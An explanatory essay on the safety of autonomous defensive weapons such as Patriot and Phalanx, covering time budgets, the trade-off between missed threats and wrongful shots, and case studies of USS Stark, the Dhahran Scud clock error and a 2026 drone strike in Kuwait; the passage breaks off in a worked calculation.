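# Safety and reliability of autonomous defensive weapons: the harm done by late and random responses

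## How an automatic defence decides to fire, and the two ways it fails

Once a commander has switched it on, an autonomous defensive weapon can detect an incoming missile, shell, rocket or drone and fire at it with little or no human action. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counted at least 89 countries with such systems. The operating principle has hardly changed. A radar finds and follows objects, a computer works out which of them are threats, and a gun or missile launcher fires at those. Militaries give this work to machines because an attack often leaves too few seconds for people to do it.

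An automatic defence can do harm in two ways. It can respond too late, or not at all, and let a warhead reach the people it protects. It can also fire at the wrong object, such as an airliner or a friendly jet.

### One engagement, step by step

On 23 June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, the forward headquarters of US forces in the Middle East. Most people had already left the base, but about 44 American soldiers stayed with two batteries of Patriot, a truck-mounted system of radar, control station and missile launchers. Qatari Patriot crews fought alongside them. General Dan Caine (2025) said in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* that the Pentagon believed this was the largest single Patriot engagement in US military history. A first lieutenant aged 25 or 26 was responsible for defending the base.

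The US Army manuals *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) and *Patriot Air Defense System* (about 2000) describe the sequence of steps a Patriot crew follows. Missiles and software have changed since then, but nearly all air defences use the same sequence.

The radar must first detect the threat. Patriot's radar searches one sector of sky by steering its beam electronically rather than rotating its antenna, so the crew must point it the right way beforehand. At Al Udeid, the order to face north came as the sun was setting. Once people have chosen the sector and turned on the transmitter, the radar searches by itself.

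When a radar echo persists, the system starts a track, which is its running estimate of where one object is and how it is moving. The estimate is rough at first and improves with each new measurement. The operators watch the tracks on two consoles and have little to do yet.

The system then classifies the object as a missile, an aircraft or a drone. Air defences generally rely on trajectory and speed to do this. According to SIPRI, the computer on the Phalanx naval gun checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the defended point, and whether its speed lies between two preset limits. These checks do not identify who the object belongs to.

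Identification is a separate step. Many missile defences use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange in which the defence sends a challenge and a friendly aircraft returns the right answer. A correct answer shows that the aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken transponder. Close-in guns seldom carry IFF. Crews therefore also enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which the computer uses to mark out zones in which it may fire. Patriot's 1987 manual lists six labels for a track, from "true friend" through "unknown" to "hostile", and the system has both automatic and manual identification modes.

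If several threats arrive together, the computer ranks them and works out which weapon should fire at which target, which engineers call the weapon–target assignment problem. Close-in guns usually fire at the most imminent threat first. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, predicts where each rocket will land to assess whether it warrants an interceptor (the missile, shell or drone that a defence fires to destroy a threat).

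A person or a computer must then authorise the shot. At Al Udeid the first human act came well before the attack, when a "hot crew" of one sergeant and four soldiers turned a key outside the vehicles to pass control of the missiles to the lieutenant inside. In automatic mode, Patriot's computer selects and engages targets unless the operators monitoring it override it. In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects and processes targets, but the operators select them and must authorise firing. Policy papers often call automatic mode "human on the loop" and semi-automatic mode "human in the loop". Caine did not say which mode the lieutenant used, only that the crew knew they would have about two minutes "to either succeed or fail".

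The launch command travels to the launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio, and the launcher runs its own countdown. No human steers the missile in flight. In the sequence the manuals describe, the control computer steers it most of the way. Near the end, the missile's receiver picks up radar energy reflected from the target, and the computer uses this closer view to correct the aim.

The last step is to check the result, since a threat that survives may need another shot. From here on, an engagement means one attempt to stop one target, from the decision to fire until the result is known. The result can be hard to determine. Caine described a sky full of debris from attacking missiles, their boosters and the Patriots, and acknowledged reports of "something getting through". Qatar said that one missile had penetrated the defences, according to Fox News' *Joint Chiefs chair Dan Caine spotlights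 44 heroes who defended US base*. A threat that gets past the defence is called a leaker.

### The kinds of system, and how long each one has

Ships often get far less than two minutes. On 30 January 2024 a missile fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it, a defence official confirmed in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun that navies treat as the last line of defence. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, and the missile was seconds from impact, according to Brad Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. US destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.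 The defence official would not say why the Gravely's longer-range weapons had not stopped this one.

Those longer shots are hurried too. Commander Jeremy Robertson of the destroyer USS Carney told reporters, including Task & Purpose, that for each missile his team had to determine whether it was inbound, whether it was within reach, and whether any sailor was on deck where the launch could hurt them. This took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment* reports that figure for anti-ship ballistic missiles.

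Land-based missile batteries, such as Patriot, protect a wide area and can detect a high-flying threat from far away. Shorter-range batteries have to react faster. The British Rapier took 6 seconds from detection to launch.

Rocket defences protect towns and bases from rockets, shells and mortar bombs. Iron Dome intercepts them with missiles, while the American C-RAM uses a land-based version of the Phalanx. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes C-RAM's safeguards. The system receives constant updates on civilian and friendly flight paths, runs only for limited periods, and fires rounds that destroy themselves if they miss. C-RAM can engage only incoming projectiles, whereas the ship version of Phalanx can also shoot at fast boats. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the greater risk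 of hitting the wrong thing on land.

Vehicle protection systems, such as the Israeli Trophy, sit on tanks and fire a burst of metal at an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was launched from at least 400 metres away. If the system reacts in 0.5 milliseconds, it can stop a missile launched from as close as 10 metres. No person can authorise a shot that quickly, and all 17 models that SIPRI found run the entire sequence automatically. The crew can switch the system off but cannot supervise individual shots.

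Counter-drone weapons are the most varied group. They include guns, small missiles, jammers and, lately, drones that ram other drones. Their targets are slow, but also small and low-flying, so radar may detect them late.

### The time budget

The time budget is the number of seconds between first detection of a threat and the last moment at which a decision to fire can still stop it. For a threat that flies straight at the defence, it is

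time budget = (detection range ÷ closing speed) − time needed to act.

The time needed to act covers everything that physics and machinery demand once the decision exists: the launcher turns, the motor ignites, the interceptor flies out. Whatever is left over is available for classifying, identifying and authorising. With invented round numbers:

| | Slow drone | Fast missile |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 5,000 m | 20,000 m |
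| Closing speed | 50 m/s | 1,000 m/s |
| Time until arrival | 100 s | 20 s |
| Time needed to act | 10 s | 10 s |
| Time budget | 90 s | 10 s |

If an operator needs 15 seconds to look at a track, compare it with the list of known flights and authorise the shot, there are 75 seconds to spare against the drone, but the authorisation always comes 5 seconds too late against the missile, however careful the operator is. Semi-automatic mode therefore can't stop the missile, and the commander must choose between automatic mode and accepting the hit. Militaries seem to set their weapons accordingly. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally run with a person supervising rather than authorising each shot, and reports that Aegis, the combat system on US destroyers and cruisers, uses its fully automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

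The subtraction makes the budget very sensitive to detection range. If the radar finds the missile at 40 kilometres instead of 20, the time until arrival doubles but the budget triples, from 10 seconds to 30. If it finds the missile at 10 kilometres, the budget is zero. The slow drone is no longer easy if it stays behind a ridge until it is 1,000 metres away, because it then arrives in 20 seconds and leaves a budget of 10, the same as the missile found at 20 kilometres.

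### Too late, or at the wrong thing

A defence can respond too late even when nothing has broken down, because every step in the sequence takes time and the delays add up. Engineers call the delay between input and response latency, and the variation in that delay jitter. A defence that must respond within 10 seconds and takes 8 on average will still fail whenever the delay reaches 11. A slow first shot may also leave no time for another.

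Firing at the wrong object starts earlier in the sequence, with a bad classification or a friendly aircraft that does not answer. In automatic mode, the system may then fire without any further check. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) makes this the main contrast with software that only advises, because a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to lethal force, while false advice does harm only if a person acts on it. One speaker at the ICRC meeting said that Iron Dome had stopped almost 90% of its targets but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats.

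An adjustment that reduces one of these failures usually increases the other. Suppose a defence's computer gives every track a threat score from 0 to 100, and the defence fires when a score is above some threshold. Over a month, its radar follows 10 missiles and 1,000 harmless objects.

| Firing threshold | Missiles it ignores | Harmless objects it fires at |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 | 0 |
| 70 | 1 | 4 |
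| 50 | 0 | 30 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 catches the last missile but causes 26 more wrongful shots. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic because harmless traffic nearly always outnumbers attackers. At a threshold of 50, the computer misclassifies only 3% of harmless objects, yet three out of every four engagements are mistakes.

Real systems often use hard limits instead of a score, with the same effect. Crews can manually adjust the range of target speeds at which Phalanx may fire. A lower minimum speed lets the gun engage slow drones, but it also brings helicopters and light aircraft into that range.

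Better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. A longer look at a track separates missiles from airliners more reliably, but it uses time the defence needs to respond. Early detection is therefore very valuable for safety, because it gives the defence more time to identify the track and still fire soon enough. Working IFF and current flight plans also help with identification, and they take almost no time to check.

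Requiring human authorisation also raises the threshold for firing. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls it a natural fail-safe, because a weapon that must stop and wait after each task cannot repeat an error many times before somebody notices. When a human only supervises the weapon, the possible damage grows with the time between the start of a failure and its correction. Phalanx, for example, fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, so it would fire 150 rounds in the two seconds a supervisor might need to grasp what is wrong and press the stop button.

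The fail-safe's reliability depends on the person. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and already expecting an attack, mistook it for a fighter descending toward them and decided to fire. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve.

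### Three meanings of "random"

After an accident, witnesses tend to say the weapon behaved randomly. "Randomly" can mean three different things, which require different remedies.

A random response may come from a fault, such as a coding error, a damaged part or enemy jamming, that makes the system behave erratically. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that a system that has failed may keep working, "but in a very altered way". This is harder to diagnose than a gun that stops working, because a gun that keeps tracking and firing on corrupted data looks normal from the console.

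An automatic defence can also surprise its operators when nothing is broken. The computer follows its rules exactly, but in a situation that nobody had in mind when writing them. A friendly jet that dives towards a ship during an exercise could pass all three Phalanx checks, because it is approaching, its predicted path ends at the ship, and its speed is within the limits. The computer would respond the same way to the same inputs every time, so only the operators' expectations were wrong. One speaker told the ICRC meeting that every autonomous weapon contains a model of the environment in which it can operate, and that it becomes unpredictable outside that environment. The crew needs tighter limits on where and when the weapon may fire, and training that covers the cases in which it will go wrong, because repairing parts does not prevent this kind of failure.

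The randomness may instead be deliberate. A designer can have the computer choose at random between options, such as two equally urgent targets, so that an attacker cannot predict what the defence will do.

Attackers study how defences behave so that they can exploit it, and Scharre lists enemy manipulation of a weapon's behaviour among the ways operators can lose control of it. If a gun always fires at the nearest object first, a cheap decoy flying slightly ahead of the real missile will draw its fire. This is one reason to make a defence hard for the enemy to predict. But Scharre also says that control requires operators to be able to predict how the system will behave where they use it, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to correct it when it does.

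These demands conflict less than they appear to, because operators and attackers need to predict different things. A crew needs to know which zones the weapon can fire into, which kinds of object it can engage, how long it stays active and how to stop it. The crew does not need to know which of two suitable launchers will fire next, which is the sort of detail that helps an attacker most. Any random choice should therefore be limited to actions the crew would accept in every case, and should never decide whether an unidentified aircraft counts as a target. Secrecy can achieve much of the same effect without randomness. For example, the rules that vehicle protection systems use to rank their targets are classified, so a crew can train on fixed behaviour that an attacker has to guess at.

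## Three attacks that drew no shot: USS Stark 1987, Dhahran 1991 and Port Shuaiba 2026

In three attacks that killed 71 Americans, the defences meant to protect them did not fire a shot. In May 1987 two missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf after its crew had left an automatic gun on stand-by. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a ballistic missile, hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, while the Patriot battery there was searching the wrong part of the sky. In March 2026 an Iranian drone that no radar had detected hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. A more autonomous weapon would probably have helped the Stark, but not the barracks or the command post.

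### USS Stark: an automatic gun on stand-by

On the evening of 17 May 1987 the frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters in the central Gulf. Iran and Iraq were at war, and Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 missions against shipping in nine months and struck 40 ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. Iraqi aircraft had never attacked an American warship, and Iraq was practically an ally. Shortly after nine o'clock an Iraqi aircraft, which the US Navy identified as a Mirage F-1 fighter, fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the Stark, and both hit. The attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, according to Crane's *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (2019).

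Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation. The U.S. Navy (2018) released his report with the opinions blacked out, but the findings of fact cover the evening almost minute by minute. The crew had some reason to be on guard. A February briefing had rated a deliberate attack on an American warship unlikely but an indiscriminate one a significant danger. On 16 May, the Stark's commander, Captain Glenn Brindel, attended another briefing that covered recent Iraqi attack flights, and Iraqi aircraft flew two more such flights the next morning.

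The table follows Sharp's findings, except for the range at first radar contact, which comes from the Naval Institute. The tactical action officer was the lieutenant in charge of the ship's control room, where the crew operated the sensors and weapons.

| Local time | Aircraft and missiles | On board the Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | Aircraft heads south over the northern Gulf | Captain tells the tactical action officer to keep a close eye on it |
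| 20:50 | Not yet on the ship's own radar | Operator of the automatic gun leaves for the toilet |
| 20:58 | About 70 nautical miles away | Ship's radar picks up the aircraft |
| 21:03 | 43 nautical miles away | Radar operator asks to send a radio warning; the officer answers "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles | Nobody notices the turn |
| 21:07 | Fires the first Exocet | Lookout sees a bright light and takes it for a surface contact; the officer notices the turn |
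| 21:08 | Fires the second Exocet | Crew sends two radio warnings and arms the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | Lookout's call of an inbound missile never reaches the officer |

The crew had far more time than most ships get. The first missile hit eleven minutes after the first radar contact, four minutes after the aircraft turned, and about two minutes after launch. Even two minutes was enough to prepare the decoy launchers, which release clouds of radar-reflecting chaff to draw a missile away from the ship. A sailor armed them that night in about 45 seconds.

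Three days earlier, an aircraft had approached the destroyer USS Coontz in the same way, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. When it came within 39 miles, the crew asked the pilot for identification, turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could be aimed at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship.

The Stark's automatic gun was a Phalanx. Brindel, the captain, said afterwards that he had kept it in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. The U.S. Navy found, however, that the gun was on stand-by throughout the attack and that nobody switched it even to manual. Its operator had left with a senior technician's permission but had told neither officer on watch, and his seat was still empty when the missiles arrived.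 Brindel also believed that his crew had set a readiness condition called Yellow, while the lieutenant believed that it was White, a lower one.

It is uncertain whether Phalanx would have stopped the missiles. The Naval Institute judges that it might have countered both if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship. The missiles came in about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the limit of the arc the gun could cover, and the Stark held a steady course throughout. The gun also had an intermittent fault, which technicians later traced to a badly connected wire. The crew had not test-fired it since 22 March, because they wrongly believed they could do so only in an approved gunnery area. Stopping only one of the missiles might not have been enough. The first Exocet did not explode, but according to Sharp's report it did more damage than the second, because it carried burning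 propellant deeper into the ship. The Naval Institute, though, attributes the casualties to the second.

Other parts of the warning chain were weak. The equipment that automatically detects and tracks aircraft on the search radar was out of order, so a sailor had to follow the Mirage by hand. A separate receiver could recognise the radar of an incoming missile and sound an alarm, but its operator had turned the sound off because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. Switching off an alarm is the most extreme way of raising its threshold to avoid false alarms, so an oversensitive sensor can lead to a late response even though it seems cautious.

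The lieutenant also had a reason to say "No, wait". Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and the US radar plane crews monitoring them called them "strike support" rather than "hostile". The Naval Institute suggests that the Navy's briefings encouraged restraint because commanders feared the embarrassment of shooting down a friendly aircraft. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Stark's crew had judged the fighter's radar to be searching rather than aiming. Everything the crew saw before 21:05 was consistent with another harmless flight.

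The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp nonetheless concluded that the ship's combat system, if used properly, could have defended the ship before it took the first hit. The Navy allowed Brindel and the lieutenant to resign without courts-martial. A little over a year after the attack, the crew of the Vincennes, in the same gulf, made the opposite mistake and fired on an aircraft that was not attacking.

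### Dhahran: how a clock error moved the radar's search area

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Scud missile flew towards Dhahran. Six Patriot batteries protected the airfields and seaports there. Alpha Battery, which was responsible for the air base, had been running continuously for more than 100 hours. It did not engage the missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

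*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to software. The auditors read the Patriot's code, checked the Army's calculations and intercepted Scuds in a simulation. Their account has held up well, although it leaves out one step that a computer scientist later supplied.

Patriot's radar first searches for Scuds with its whole beam. When it detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. The computer then sets a small area, called a range gate, around that point and discards all echoes from outside it. If an object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud, and the battery can track it and fire.

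The prediction therefore depends on accurate timing. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew started the system and stored the count as a whole number, which reached 36,000 after an hour and 3,600,000 after 100 hours. Before using this number in calculations, the computer had to multiply it by 0.1 to convert it into seconds.

A computer that works in binary cannot store 0.1 exactly. In decimal notation, one third is 0.333…, and anyone who stops writing after a few digits has a number that is slightly too small. In binary the same thing happens to one tenth, which is 0.000110011001100… without end. Patriot's registers, the small stores in which the computer does its arithmetic, held only 24 bits and cut off the rest. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was 0.1 ×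 (1 − 2⁻²⁰). That is too small by about one part in a million, so the converted time fell behind by the same proportion:

time error = running time ÷ 2²⁰ = running time ÷ 1,048,576

One hundred hours are 360,000 seconds, which gives an error of 0.3433 seconds. A third of a second hardly matters on a wristwatch, but a Scud covers several hundred metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the gate would move:

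| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances in the last column are the time errors multiplied by a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as about Mach 5, or 1,700 metres per second, which would make the last shift nearer 575 metres. Patriot could not have tracked the Scud at either speed. The gate had moved by 20% after 8 hours and by 50% after about 20 hours, at which point Patriot could no longer track a Scud. These percentages imply a gate about 275 metres wide. The missile was at the gate's edge at 20 hours and two and a half gate widths from its centre at 100 hours.

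### Why the error did not cancel out

Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses, not how long the system has been on. If both pulse times are too small by the same third of a second, that shared error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. The remaining error, one part in a million of a very short interval, is insignificant.

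He inquired further and found the missing step in an earlier repair. The original software was about 20 years old, and the Army had modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One modification added a more accurate way of converting clock time, but the programmers did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. As a result, the computer sometimes subtracted a time converted the old way from one converted the new way.

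Suppose that two radar pulses are exactly one second apart, after 100 hours of running:

| Method of conversion | First pulse (seconds) | Second pulse (seconds) | Difference (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact time | 360,000.0000 | 360,001.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Old conversion for both | 359,999.6567 | 360,000.6567 | 1.0000 |
| Old for the first, new for the second | 359,999.6567 | 360,001.0000 | 1.3433 |

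With the old conversion in both places, the computer would have correctly placed a missile flying at 2,000 metres per second 2,000 metres further along its path. With the two conversions mixed, it placed the missile 2,687 metres further along and searched there. The old software's error did no harm because it was consistent, but the half-finished improvement made the software inconsistent, which moved the gate.

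The Army had also changed how it used Patriot. The system was designed to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and its designers expected crews to move it every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in permanent positions and faced missiles that flew more than twice as fast. The shift of the gate grows with the target's speed and the running time, so against a Mach 2 aircraft after four hours, the same timing fault would have moved the gate by only about 9 metres.

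UNIDIR's warning about systems that keep working in an altered way closely fits Alpha Battery. Its radar was still searching, and nothing prevented the launchers from firing. The failure was not random in the strict sense, because the computer would have made the same error every time under the same conditions. It was also not slow, because the computer could calculate the wrong position as quickly as the right one.

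### Two weeks of warnings

The Army knew about the problem before the attack. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing the 20% shift after 8 hours. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems that long. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy and released a correction on 16 February.

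They did not use the data to work out when the system would become useless. The calculation is simple because the error grows in proportion to running time. If the gate moves 20% in 8 hours, it moves 50% in 20 hours. GAO made this extrapolation afterwards.

On 21 February the Project Office sent Patriot users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. The office did not say how long was too long, so a crew could not tell from the message whether it applied to a system that had been on for a day or a month. Officials told GAO they had seen no need for more detailed guidance because they assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets. Alpha Battery's 100 hours began on about the day of the message, or shortly before.

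The Scud struck on 25 February. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, ten days after its release, because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

The crew could have reset the clock to zero by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. One restart on the morning of 25 February would have reduced the error to a harmless level. A message telling crews to restart every eight hours would have protected them better than the one the Project Office sent. The Project Office could have sent it on 11 February, without waiting for new code or an aircraft to deliver it.

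The clock error took away Patriot's chance to intercept the Scud, but how good that chance was remains in dispute. Skeel notes that critics had raised serious doubts about Patriot's ability to hit Scuds at all, so no one can say whether the 28 soldiers would have lived without the error.

### Restart, record and test for longer

A scheduled restart limits any error that builds up while a system runs, including errors nobody has discovered yet, but the battery cannot defend anything while it restarts. Three 90-second restarts a day would have put a Patriot out of action for four and a half minutes, or 0.3% of the time, and the gate would never have moved more than 55 metres. Neighbouring batteries with overlapping coverage can take turns restarting so that one is always on. The crew can also schedule restarts for quiet periods, whereas a fault can occur during an attack.

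Installing new software was more disruptive because each change required a shutdown of at least one to two hours. The Army modified the Patriot software six times during the conflict. A commander under missile attack has good reason to hesitate before switching off a battery for two hours, but a 90-second restart is a much easier decision if someone has explained what it prevents.

Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided not to use the available portable ones because they feared that the recorders could shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and their recordings revealed the clock error. The Americans' fear was reasonable, since a battery that shuts down during an attack is useless. But without recordings, the Army had to learn about its own weapon mainly from what crews remembered and what an ally chose to share. A recorder that only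 receives data from the system and cannot send anything back would remove most of the risk of a shutdown, and designers can include one from the start far more easily than crews can add one during a war.

A long enough test could have found the fault even earlier. After one hour the gate had moved 7 metres, less than 3% of its width, which a tester could easily have mistaken for measurement error. An endurance test keeps the system on for at least as long as crews might use it, presents it with simulated targets at intervals, and checks whether its accuracy changes. For Patriot in 1991, even a test lasting one working day would have revealed the trend. Army officials told GAO after the war that they had carried out an endurance test to make sure that long running times caused no other problems.

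An endurance test can miss failures if it assumes shorter runs than crews make in the field. The Project Office believed that crews would not run Patriot for eight hours at a time, and testers who shared that belief would have stopped too early. The software could show the hours since the last restart on the operator's screen and raise an alarm at eight, so that the crew would not depend on a message from the Project Office in Alabama.

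### Port Shuaiba: a drone that no sensor detected

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. During the build-up, American commanders had spread out forces that Iran might target. They had moved an Army operations centre from Camp Arifjan, a large base in Kuwait, to Port Shuaiba, a working seaport nearby. Most of the centre's staff were reservists who organised supplies.

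At about 7 a.m. on 1 March the soldiers took shelter in bunkers. At around 9:38 an all-clear came over the port's loudspeaker, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. Just before 10 a drone came through the roof of the command post and exploded, killing six soldiers and wounding 35. Investigators identified it as a jet-powered version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, a US official said in ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026).

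The Army gave its investigation report to the families of the dead and has not published it. The Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes a copy that the agency obtained on 2 December. The report has nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of which are completely blacked out. It found that no radar "or other defensive measures" had detected the drone, and that no alarm sounded before the impact. The published accounts do not explain why the radars missed it.

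The missed detection prevented both a shot and a warning, although the bunkers were close and the soldiers had used them that same morning. The all-clear may have been accurate when it came. The port is about 65 miles (104 kilometres) from the Iranian border. A drone that covers that distance in 20 minutes flies at roughly 310 kilometres an hour, so a faster one on a direct route would still have been on the far side of the border at 9:38. But an all-clear covers only the threats that sensors have found so far, so at a site that cannot detect drones, it gives people very little information about the next one.

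The Army concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent injury and death. According to its report, all American bases in Kuwait had layered defences against ballistic missiles and drones, and the port had bunkers, blast walls and a loudspeaker alarm. The unredacted parts recommend commendations for the soldiers who responded and no disciplinary action for anyone. The move to the port was also meant to prevent one strike on Camp Arifjan from hitting everybody.

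Many survivors disagree, and some of their strongest evidence is in the Army's own report. ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding* (2026) summarises their sworn statements. Several soldiers had tried to get a specialised counter-drone system for the port in the days before the strike. One noted that the Army had called it "not a priority" for the site. Another said that his unit had asked for overhead cover for the tin-roofed operations centre, and that the Army refused because another location had priority. The night before the strike, soldiers saw small quadcopter drones hovering over the port, apparently watching it. The soldiers had nothing to shoot them down with and no clear plan for responding. Major Billy Key said he had reported the drones up the chain of command and knew of no action that followed.

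The Associated Press had earlier reported that the only American air defence in the area was a Patriot system near Camp Arifjan, more than 10 miles away. The system was poorly equipped to shoot down Iranian drones, the kind of weapon used in the attack. The dispersal plan had moved people away from the most likely target, but also away from the Patriot system that protected it.

Officers told the Associated Press that the two generals who carried out the plan knew that the port lacked drone defences, and that they were following orders from higher commands. The agency based its account on interviews with 13 soldiers and cautions that people involved in a battle often disagree about it. Soldiers who lost friends may also judge their commanders harshly. But whether requests for a roof or a counter-drone system were refused is a question of fact, and several witnesses described such refusals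 under oath. Those refusals are hard to reconcile with "every effort". The Army could argue more narrowly that it had too little equipment for every site and made a reasonable choice about where to put it, but the open parts of the report contain little of the analysis that this defence would need.

The official who spoke to ABC News said the investigation had aimed to establish the facts rather than wrongdoing, which would have required a different kind of inquiry. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the strike, has filed a complaint with Congress and wants outsiders to investigate. A new inquiry would help designers of defences most by explaining why the radars missed the drone. The drone may have flown too low, approached from a direction that no radar covered, or looked like something harmless, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

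### Where a faster or more autonomous weapon would have helped

The three defences broke down at different points in the sequence from detection to firing.

| | Where the sequence broke | Would a faster weapon have helped? | Would more autonomy have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark | Nobody switched on the gun or ordered a shot | No, the crew had minutes to act | Probably |
| Dhahran | The computer could not hold a track | No | No, Patriot already had an automatic mode |
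| Port Shuaiba | No sensor detected the drone | No | No |

A faster weapon would have made no difference in any of the three attacks. Delay inside a weapon does let missiles through, especially when many arrive together, but in these attacks the time was lost elsewhere. The Stark's crew waited for a clearer sign of danger, and the corrected software for Dhahran took ten days to arrive.

Of the three attacks, the one on the Stark is the strongest argument for autonomy. A Phalanx in automatic mode could have fired at the Exocets even though a crew member had left for the toilet, the crew assumed the Iraqi aircraft was friendly, and the lookout's call never reached the officer in charge. It would still have needed a working wiring connection and a missile outside its blind zone, so success was far from certain.

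Leaving the gun on automatic at all times would have endangered the friendly and neutral aircraft that crossed those waters every day, because Phalanx cannot distinguish them from hostile ones. The U.S. Naval Institute proposes instead that the officer should have switched the gun to automatic when the fighter turned towards the ship. A crew can agree on such a rule in advance, for example to switch the gun to automatic and call the captain to the control room whenever a military aircraft within 40 miles turns towards the ship. The crew can then weigh the risk while there is time to think, and the gun is ready if an attack comes. The rule would still have depended on somebody noticing the turn, which on the Stark took two minutes. A computer could detect the turn and sound an alarm without any authority to fire.

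At Dhahran, automatic mode would have used the same faulty prediction. The crew could not have intercepted the Scud manually either, because they relied on the same computer to find it. Automation would have helped if it had checked the system itself, for instance by comparing each predicted position with the raw radar echoes and alerting the crew when the gap between them grew.

An autonomous counter-drone gun might have saved lives at Port Shuaiba, mainly because such a gun usually comes with a radar built to find small, low-flying objects. A warning from that radar could have sent the soldiers back to their bunkers even if the gun had missed. The gun would have had no target if it had relied on the sensors that covered the port that morning.

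## How delay lets missiles through: a worked raid

None of the defences in those three attacks fired even once. A defence that fires and misses can often try again, and delay then lets missiles through by using up the time for a second or third try. The effect of delay is simple to calculate when one missile arrives. When many arrive together, the defence must also share its launchers and radars among them.

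### How many shots fit

In a tactic analysts call shoot-look-shoot, the defence fires, checks the result, and fires again if the target is still flying. Atkinson and Kress note in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* that drones and long-range missiles may leave time for several attempts, while a rocket or mortar bomb may leave time for only one.

Suppose a radar detects a missile 90 seconds before the last moment at which an interceptor could hit it. The defence takes 15 seconds to react, which covers tracking, classifying and authorising. Each attempt then takes 25 seconds, including the interceptor's flight and the check afterwards. The time budget, in which a decision to fire can still help, is therefore 90 − 25 = 65 seconds. The number of attempts is

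shots = (warning time − reaction time) ÷ time per attempt, rounded down,

which gives (90 − 15) ÷ 25 = 3. If the kill probability is 0.7, each shot misses with probability 0.3, and the missile leaks only if all three miss:

leakage = (1 − kill probability)^shots = 0.3³ = 2.7%.

A further 30 seconds of delay leaves 45 seconds, enough for one shot, and 30% of missiles leak.

| Reaction time | Shots that fit | Missiles that leak |
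|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 s | 3 | 2.7% |
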